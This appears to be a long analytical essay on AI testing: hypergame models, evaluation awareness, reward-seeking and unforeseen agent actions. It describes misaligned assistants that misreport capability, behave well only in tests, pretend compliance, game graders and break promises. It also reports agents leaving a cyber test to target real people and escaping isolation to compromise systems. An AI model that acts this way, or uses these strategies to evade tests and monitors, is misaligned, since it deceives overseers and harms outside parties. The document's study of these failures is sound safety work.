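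Foxabbott and colleagues represent the game with influence diagrams, in which circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. Solid arrows show what an event or payoff depends on, and dotted arrows show what a player sees before deciding. In the real game, a dotted arrow runs from the AI system's capability to the tester's decision. The system's diagram lacks this arrow, so in that diagram the tester decides without seeing the capability.

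In the standard version with several players, everyone has the same correct diagram in mind. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption by attaching the players' beliefs to each diagram. If $\mathcal{M}^H$ is the real diagram and $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the AI system's, two objects describe the whole situation:

$$S^H = (\mathcal{M}^H;\; H \to S^H,\; A \to S^A), \qquad S^A = (\mathcal{M}^A;\; H \to S^A,\; A \to S^A).$$

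Here $H$ is the human tester, $A$ is the AI system, and an arrow means "is certain of". $S^H$ is the true situation. Following the arrows gives beliefs of any depth, such as the tester's belief that the system believes she is looking for danger. This is a level 2 hypergame, because the tester knows that the pictures differ and the AI system doesn't. The framework also allows a player to spread probability over several pictures. It does not require a common prior, and a common prior could not produce the beliefs in this example.

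The main theorem is that these diagrams are equivalent to game trees with the same kind of attached beliefs. An analyst can convert either into the other without changing the payoffs that players expect. The diagrams are more compact and show dependencies more clearly, but they cannot describe any situation that the trees can't. The trees are a version of Harsanyi's games without the common prior, so an analyst can model this kind of mistaken AI system without hypergame theory.

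### Working upwards from the deepest belief

The theorem also guarantees a Nash equilibrium if the game is finite and players remember what they have seen and done. Foxabbott and colleagues nevertheless consider it unrealistic here. The equilibrium has to specify what the tester would do if the AI system's picture were true. The real tester is certain that it is false, so her plan for that case doesn't affect the payoff she expects, and any plan, even deciding at random, counts as a best response. But the AI system thinks she shares its picture and acts rationally, so it has no reason to expect random decisions from her.

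Such an equilibrium also predicts very little, because an AI system that expects a random decision does equally well with any report. Honest reports and constant high reports therefore also fit an equilibrium. The Bayesian version of the coding example avoids this problem by treating the imagined overseer as a separate type that must also choose a best response. The same requirement would rule out the random plan here, but would still allow an odd equilibrium in which the system always reports high and the imagined tester releases it only after a high report.

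Foxabbott and colleagues propose recursive best response instead. The analyst assumes that players' beliefs about each other's beliefs are nested only to a limited depth, fixes what the deepest imagined player expects, and works out that player's best response. The analyst then uses that response to work out the best response one level up, and so on.

| Player | What this player expects | Best response |
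|---|---|---|
| **The tester, as the AI system imagines her** | honest reports | releases the system only after a low report |
| **The AI system** | release only after a low report | always reports low |
| **The real tester** | a low report every time | releases the system only if the report is true |

This gives the expected result without arbitrary plans. If the probability of high capability is $p$, the AI system's average payoff is $1-2p$ and the tester's is $1-p$, so the same mistake lowers both payoffs more when high capability is more common.

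The analyst has to assume from the start that the imagined tester expects honest reports. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that the AI system may think testers expect honesty by default and do not model it as pursuing a payoff. If the imagined tester expected random reports instead, she would ignore them and always release the system, since releasing it is worth 0.4 to her. The AI system would then have no reason to prefer a low report. Level-k models also depend on a starting assumption of this kind. Here, the assumption would have to come from evidence about what the particular system expects of testers.

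The method also requires that every situation a player can face appear in at least one picture the player considers possible. It therefore does not cover an overseer who finds altered test files and had never imagined that they could be altered.

### A thousand clean tests

An AI system may instead understand what a test is for but be unable to tell which tasks are tests. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) study this problem with a coding assistant that can write either secure or vulnerable code. A company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if the company finds no vulnerable code. The company expects 10,000 real uses after release. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write vulnerable code in real use.

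A naive safety argument assumes that a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code in a fixed 1% of tasks. Such an assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. After clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would therefore be below 1 in 20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues then consider misaligned assistants that choose when to write vulnerable code. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about what the assistant can recognise. The 1% in the fourth row is illustrative.

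| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Vulnerable uses if released | Chance of misalignment after clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes vulnerable code at a fixed 1% rate** | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| **Recognises every test** | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| **Cannot tell tests from real use** | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| **Recognises 1% of real uses but no tests** | 100% | 100 | 50% |

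If an assistant recognises every test, it writes secure code until its release and vulnerable code afterwards, so the company learns nothing about the assistant's intentions. The tests can still show that the assistant is able to write secure code, which helps if the company is worried about incompetence.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, it has to choose one probability $p$ of writing vulnerable code and apply it everywhere. A vulnerable use is worth 1 to it, a secure use is worth $u$, and not being released is worth 0. It maximises

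$$(1-p)^{1000} \times [\,p + (1-p)u\,] \times 10{,}000,$$

which is its chance of passing multiplied by its payoff after release. The best choice is

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{1-u} \cdot \frac{1000}{1001},$$

or zero if this is negative. The table assumes $u = 0$, which gives $p = 1/1001$. The assistant then passes with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or about 37%.

Running 10,000 tests would reduce the harm this assistant does but barely change how often it is caught. The assistant would lower $p$ to 1/10,001 and still pass about 37% of the time, but it would then write vulnerable code in only one real use on average.

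These figures depend heavily on $u$, as the following results for 1,000 tests show.

| Value of a secure use to the assistant ($u$) | Rate of vulnerable code | Chance that it passes | Vulnerable uses if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 50% | practically zero | about 5,000 |
| **−0.001** | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| **0** | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| **0.001** | 0% | 100% | 0 |

If secure work is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as vulnerable work, it never misbehaves, because misbehaving would risk losing 10,000 uses that it values slightly. If secure work has a slightly negative value to the assistant, more tests do catch it more often. At a value of −0.001, running 10,000 tests would lower its chance of passing from 14% to about 1 in 60,000.

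*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two ways such tests can help. Testing can screen out a misaligned system before release, or discipline it so that it behaves well some of the time even after release. Anyone making a safety argument should state which of these it relies on, because a disciplined system is still misaligned and may behave differently once it can recognise real use.

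Both effects require the assistant to be unsure whether a task is a test or real. The company can arrange this by running separate copies or resetting the assistant's memory, so that it doesn't know how many tasks it has done. If the assistant does remember, the company could keep it unsure by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this helps only if the company can commit to releasing the assistant after the number of tests drawn. A misaligned assistant is certain to misbehave at the last possible task, since it knows that this one must be real. A company that reaches that task has therefore learned nothing from the clean record, and will release the assistant only if it would have done so without any tests.

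### Signs that a task is real

Most AI systems can probably recognise some tests but not all. Kovařík and colleagues use a model from Chen and colleagues in which some tasks contain an unmistakable sign of whether they are tests or real use, and the rest give no information. In this model, a misaligned assistant behaves well when it sees a sign of a test and misbehaves when it sees a sign of real use. When it sees no sign, its behaviour depends on how common the signs are.

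Suppose that a fraction $Q$ of real uses contain such a sign, that no tests do, and that secure work is worth 0 to the assistant. It could wait for the signs, pass every test and misbehave in $10{,}000\,Q$ real uses. Misbehaving in a small fraction $p$ of unmarked tasks as well would add about $10{,}000\,p(1-Q)$, but would put the payoff from waiting at risk with a probability of about $1000p$. This is worthwhile only if

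$$1 - Q > 1000\,Q,$$

that is, if $Q$ is below 1/1001. If even one real use in a thousand is unmistakably real, the assistant always passes and the tests reveal nothing about its intentions. Adding tests would only give it more reason to wait.

Signs that give away the tests do harm in a different way, by letting the assistant write vulnerable code more often in real use without lowering its chance of passing. If it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests but can't identify any real uses, it behaves well in those 900 and treats all other cases as if only 100 of them were tests. It still passes about 37% of the time, but it now writes vulnerable code in about 100 real uses instead of 10.

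Kovařík and colleagues also drop the assumption that the company notices all harm. They add an action called "pretend", which looks secure to the company but serves a misaligned assistant better than real compliance does, so the assistant never has a reason to comply. In the model with $u = 0$, if pretending is worth more than about a thousandth as much as openly vulnerable code, the assistant pretends every time and passes every test. Making the tests more realistic would not help, because the company would be looking for the wrong thing. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm as small as the company likes.

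None of this requires the assistant to reason about tests. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a system may react to test-like features by accident or use them to pursue different aims in different settings, and that test results look the same in both cases.

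### How closely tests can resemble real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to make tests look more like real use. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. In their study of OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 classified nearly all traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

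Tasks that involve tools are harder to copy, because the results of a command depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate these results. When the simulator had no extra help, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

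This is good evidence that typical tasks look alike, but an average close to chance does not rule out a rare sign that only real use contains. In the coding example, one such sign per thousand uses would be enough to make the tests uninformative. Similarly, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. New tools could also create situations that old conversations do not contain.

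Even if a system suspects it is being tested, the result may not be misleading. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If a high-stakes request makes a system suspect a test, the same request should make it equally suspicious in real use, so its behaviour in the test is still representative. Suspicion caused by artificial-looking files can make the result misleading, because real users will not have such files.

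### What a safety argument should state

The AI system in the honesty game knows that it is being tested but is wrong about the test's purpose. The coding assistant that cannot tell tests from real use knows the number of tests, the release rule and what counts as a failure. It doesn't know whether its current task is a test, but it has no false beliefs about the game, so an ordinary game of imperfect information can describe its situation without a hypergame.

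Suppose the coding assistant faces 1,000 tests, but cannot tell them from real use and is also wrong about how many there are. If it believes there are 100, it writes vulnerable code in one task in 101 and passes with a probability of about 1 in 21,000, which is close to the naive estimate. If it believes there are 10,000, it passes about 90% of the time, but writes vulnerable code in one real use on average. The company could see the same clean record in either case, so to interpret the record it would need to know what the assistant believed.

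*EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence in AI developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. It notes that a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

A safety argument based on clean tests should therefore state its assumption that the system will not see anything in real use that it could never see in a test. In Chen and colleagues' exact version of this assumption, everything the system can observe has at least some fixed positive probability of appearing in each test. They prove that enough tests will then almost certainly catch a misaligned system, provided that it would rather not be released than behave well. The number of tests needed may be very large. If a sign of real use appears in only one test in 100,000, there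 is about a 1% chance that at least one of the company's 1,000 tests contains it.

If the system can recognise the test, as in the honesty game, this assumption is false. Anyone making the argument then has to explain what the system believes the test is measuring, and why its behaviour under that belief is a good guide to its behaviour in use.

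## What AI systems believe about the interaction they are in

A safety argument that depends on what an AI system believes about its tests needs evidence of those beliefs. Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell a test from real use. "Belief" here is a hypothesis, like "payoff" in the earlier examples. An analyst attributes to the system whichever picture of its situation best predicts what it does.

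### Telling tests from real use

The simplest method is to show a model the record of a conversation or coding session and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* reports that Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 records from 61 sources. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The best overall score was 0.83, and scores reached 0.95 on records of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model scored below a simple human baseline.

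*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It chooses up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies did better than its predecessors. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

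A model that recognises a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on awareness, assuming that the models answer honestly. Researchers also look for awareness in models' written reasoning, which gives a lower bound because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

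How often a model writes that it is being tested is a lower bound on how often it believes so, and this lower bound can rise quickly during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined versions of o3 from a training stage aimed only at capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

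### Mistakes in both directions

Models mistake some tests for real use. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations as tests. It classified the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues as tests at most 2.6 times as often, or at most about 13% of the time, and took the rest for real use.

The 5% are errors in the other direction, and many were conversations in which users were informally testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. GPT-5.2 was partly right about the informal tests, since it was being tested by users rather than by its developer.

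Because real use is far more common than testing, a model that mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests can be wrong most of the times it judges that it is in a test. Suppose a model recognises all of 1,000 traditional tests and mistakes 5% of 10,000 real conversations for tests. It then judges 1,500 times that it is in a test, and a third of those judgements are wrong. With a million real conversations, 98% of those judgements would be wrong.

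*EvalDetectBench* found many more errors of this kind in real coding sessions. Six models judged sessions that users had held with each of the six. On average, the judges answered "test" for 41% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.5, 53% of those with a GPT model and 60% of those with a Gemini model. Their answers thus depended partly on which model had acted as the agent, which has nothing to do with whether the session was real.

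It is unclear why these rates are so much higher than 5%. The studies used different models and questions, and coding sessions may look more like tests than ordinary chats do. A question that mentions evaluation may also make a model more likely to report one. Neither figure shows how often models form the belief when nobody asks. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies and about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent. The model did not show in any of these cases that it knew it was in real use.

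A model can also recognise a test but be wrong about its purpose, like the AI system in the honesty game. OpenAI describes a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions, when it should refuse them. Models also make mistakes about who is playing. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. This may not be a real mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety.

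Even when a model answers correctly, it can be hard to tell what game it thinks is being played. *EvalDetectBench* asked GPT-5.4 about records from two benchmarks built on practical work. GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked whether the motive was to get a task done or to measure the model, but more than 89% of the time when asked about the origin of the same records. Both answers are reasonable, since people can build a benchmark from useful tasks. But an analyst who asked only about motive would conclude that GPT-5.4 mistook these tests for real use.

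### What changes when the belief changes

Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have acted the same way anyway. Anthropic's latest figures suggest that recognition often affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

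cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection seems right. Since a model that recognises a test may behave either better or worse than usual, the 43% doesn't show whether the audits understate or overstate its misbehaviour in real use. A judge's view that a belief was connected to a choice also doesn't show what the model would have chosen without the belief. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its risk assessment.

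*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests whether telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. The task offered a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it took the shortcut in 7%. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

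The author calls the result tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, with a line chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. It is also unclear which belief the line changed. Fable 5.2 may have thought the task was real work until it read the line. Or it may have already suspected a test but thought that only its results counted, and learned from the line that its conduct did too. A version of the line that mentioned a benchmark for speed would help distinguish these explanations, because it would reveal the test without suggesting that anyone was measuring conduct.

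*Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments on tests for covert misbehaviour, in which a model's explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. A model can therefore look safer in a test partly because it has recognised that it is being tested.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Prompts are an unreliable way to change a model's beliefs, because a capable model may doubt what a prompt says or treat it as part of a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed beliefs through training instead. It tested whether models try to please the grader, the automated process that scores their work during training, or the people they are meant to serve. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what those people want, so the researchers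 had to make a model believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the people want.

The researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, from a fictional world in which the belief was true. They then trained the model under study on these documents, using about 4,600 for each side of a disagreement. The documents described what the grader and the people preferred but never how AI systems behaved, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

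An early version of the method was meant to change the model's belief about only one party, but it also changed the model's belief about another. The researchers tested it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style of code, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore trains two copies of a model on documents in which the grader and the other party want opposite things, with their preferences swapped between the copies.

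To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weaknesses in that model's training.

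They then applied the method to four versions of o3, taken from early to late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Most experiments used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, a fictional European law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little.

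Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a certain tool, but the model could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
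|---|---|---|---|
| **Early version of o3** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late version of o3** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In one run, the late version recalled from the documents that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would check whether the code passed its tests, and broke the promise. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the swap also made a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

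The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before the researchers trained it on any documents. It may have assumed all along that the grader rewarded completion, in which case documents confirming this would have changed little. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents, which discuss honesty at length, may have made the models more honest in general. This would help explain why the early version broke the promise much less often after training on either set than before.

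### An experiment on a subjective game

In hypergame notation, let $m$ stand for the model, $g$ for the grader and $l$ for the leadership. The two copies of the late version came from the same training run and faced the same task with the same tools. The researchers changed only $R_{mg}$ and $R_{ml}$, the model's views of what the grader and the leadership want. The large difference in behaviour is therefore good evidence that these views affect what the model does. This is also a better test than the usual hypergame analysis, which infers a player's picture of the game from the same move that the picture is supposed to explain.

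The 78 points measure the grader's influence relative to the leadership's. Suppose that switching the grader's preference from honesty to completion raises the rate of broken promises by $x$ points, that switching the leadership's preference in the same direction raises it by $y$, and that the effects simply add up. The two conditions switch the preferences in opposite directions, so

$$\text{difference} = x - y.$$

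For the late version, $x - y = 78$. Since $x$ cannot exceed 100, $y$ is at most 22, so the grader clearly had more influence. The early version's 16 points could mean that the grader had a little influence and the leadership none, or that both had a lot. The rise from 16 to 78 could come from more attention to the grader or less attention to the leadership. The style experiments favour the first explanation, because if only the leadership had lost influence, the balance between it and users would also have shifted. But they can't rule out that all three other parties lost influence together.

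The experiment also doesn't establish whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. A Bayesian game with one type of model for each set of beliefs would describe the result as well as a hypergame would, since the model knew all the parties and actions involved.

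The results come from short programming tasks and one training run of one model family. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. On two of the four main sets of style tasks, the evidence for a rise was mixed. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks, so a small difference could mean either that a model isn't motivated by the grader or that it didn't recall the belief. The researchers also warn that future models may notice implanted beliefs and hide their reactions.

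However, a comparison with two models from other researchers, at Redwood Research, supports the interpretation. Redwood had trained the models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat on the tests. In the simplest style experiment, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. The corresponding shifts for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points. The documents didn't mention cheating, so the models trained by Redwood had apparently learned something more general than a few tricks.

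Researchers who build hypergames into simulations also decide what each player believes, but they may do so to replicate human reasoning. Trencsenyi describes a guessing-game system that he and his colleagues built for this purpose. An umpire program keeps the players apart, runs the game and checks their moves. The designers supply the structure of the players' beliefs about one another, so a humanlike guess is evidence that the design works, but little evidence of how a language model pictures other players when nobody has given it a hypergame.

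### Whether stated beliefs drive behaviour

A model's written statements about its situation may have little to do with its behavior. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open models with their written answers. They looked for a pattern in the internal activity that distinguished prompts about talking to a real user from prompts about talking to an AI evaluator. In each model's best layer, this pattern also separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7.

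The models rarely mentioned the test, though. When they answered 1,000 of the honesty questions three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The strength of the internal pattern on a question barely predicted whether the answer would contain such a sign. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than for a random pattern. Yet when the researchers strengthened the test side of the pattern, models more often wrote about being tested. An internal state can evidently influence what a model writes without being the usual reason for it. The experiment measured only what models wrote about tests, so it doesn't show whether the change made them more honest.

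OpenAI has evidence that how much a model says about being evaluated depends on more than whether it recognises the evaluation. In one version of a test, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that a high score will prevent its release. In a second version, it learns that a low score will prevent its release. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the first version. The model learns that it is being evaluated in both versions, so recognition cannot explain the difference. The model apparently wrote more about the evaluation in the first version because a high score would prevent its release.

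Changes in stated reasoning are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In a test involving a survey of the model's preferences, o3 reasoned about oversight more and more during training, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. In a test that tempted it to falsify records, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs in the late training version to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the released model learned to act well for better reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. As in the Google training run, a model mentioning a motive less often is weak evidence that the motive has gone.

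The contrastive experiment avoids much of this problem because it measures what a model does under different beliefs, rather than relying on what it writes about them. Højmark and colleagues also cite two findings by Anthropic about beliefs that models didn't state. Internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so at least in training, the model earned part of its reward by taking the grader into account.

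## Actions by AI agents that their overseers had not foreseen

In the coding example, the agent could do something that its overseer had never thought of. Nobody knows how often real overseers are in that position. To count unforeseen actions, researchers have to detect them, and most detection methods look for actions somebody has already thought of.

Most published rates are for reward hacking by routes the researchers knew about. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for seven leading agents, and 57.1% of their runs counted as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with more natural opportunities, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

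*BAITBENCH* presents its figure as a lower bound on how often agents pursue such shortcuts when they are available. The figure could be too high as an estimate for everyday work, because many tasks may not offer an easy shortcut. These benchmarks show that agents often take an unintended action when they find one, but they don't measure how often the overseer had failed to think of it. The best evidence on that comes from individual cases.

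### Why nobody can list everything an agent might do

An overseer can give an agent a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, with one line in a settings file. That line lets the agent do anything the programs on the machine can do. A browser is similar, because each website it can reach offers further actions.

Combinations of steps add many more actions that an overseer may not have foreseen. If an agent can take 20 kinds of step, and the overseer has checked each of them, there are still 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five steps. Most of these are pointless, but some combine harmless steps into a harmful result. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and to post on a public page can publish the files.

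Some actions are possible only because someone made a mistake in building the system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what a capable model could do in a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The exercise uncovered an error in the cloud settings that let attackers impersonate other users. The platform's builders could not have listed this as a possible action because they did not know about the error.

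An overseer can also miscount the players. If it runs ten agents on separate tasks, it may picture ten games with one agent in each. But if the agents find a way to communicate, any of the 45 possible pairs could cooperate.

### Passing a test without doing the task

Coding agents produce more code than any developer can review. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that oversight is then reduced to automated tests. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them as a real user would. Every leading agent scored at or near the maximum on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones.

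Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an agent that tries honestly but isn't good enough may also write a program whose parts work separately but fail together. Smaller models had larger gaps, which also fits this explanation.

METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time.

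| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| **As failures** | 11.3 hours |
| **Leaves them out** | 71 hours |
| **As successes** | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. But an overseer who had not thought of cheating would have counted those runs as successes and got an estimate more than twenty times as high as the one from METR's standard method.

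Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. The tasks were hard enough that a model might try to cheat, but Gui had removed the real solutions from the environment and blocked the internet, so there was no answer to copy. Nearly every model still searched for a ready-made solution, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Most of the searches came on the hardest tasks.

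Agents have also won games by changing the conditions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues, who told models to beat a strong chess engine. Reasoning models often tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. The rules of chess define every legal move, but the models played through a computer that also let them act outside those rules.

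Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, most of which had nothing to do with code. In one of them, a model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one article is empty. The automatic check tests only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check and invented a summary of the missing article. Every model in the study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings.

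### People and agents nobody had counted

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 that affected people outside the test. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, each of which had to break into a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the test's scope and directed at real people and organisations.

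Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI writes that it "did not anticipate" agents using their internet access in this way. It hadn't forbidden this, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary before. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went outside the test.

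The 10 runs are not independent evidence of how common this is, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left. That agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. AISI's picture of the test lacked two kinds of player: outsiders an agent might approach and other agents that might help it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a larger failure of the same kind. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another during internal tests, also in July 2026, but they communicated, reached the internet, and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but it had flaws that nobody knew about.

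Tasks that looked impossible were a large part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents had a mistaken picture of the game too. Most of them already had the right answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, as the public version of the test does. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which could not have raised their scores because OpenAI's version did not make this check.

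It is also hard to say what "the overseer" knew. One OpenAI team had seen an agent exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know that such a channel existed or how much it mattered. A hypergame with OpenAI as one player would have to give it a single picture of the game, even though different parts of the company had different pictures. An analyst could represent the two teams as separate players, but this would make the model larger.

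### A network with no planned way in

AISI's experts build planned chains of weaknesses into its usual test networks, so the designers know at least one way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, the network took five months to build, and AISI had not expected models to break in so soon.

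GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so both Astra models probably have a high success rate on this network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

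The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards and, for technical reasons, some Windows security features. Automatic protection was running on the network's computers, but no person or AI system was defending the network. It was small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow. Zorz adds that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first.

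The router error makes the test weaker evidence of what the models could do against a well-run company. But it also makes the test a better example of a missing action, because the designers had created a way in without noticing it.

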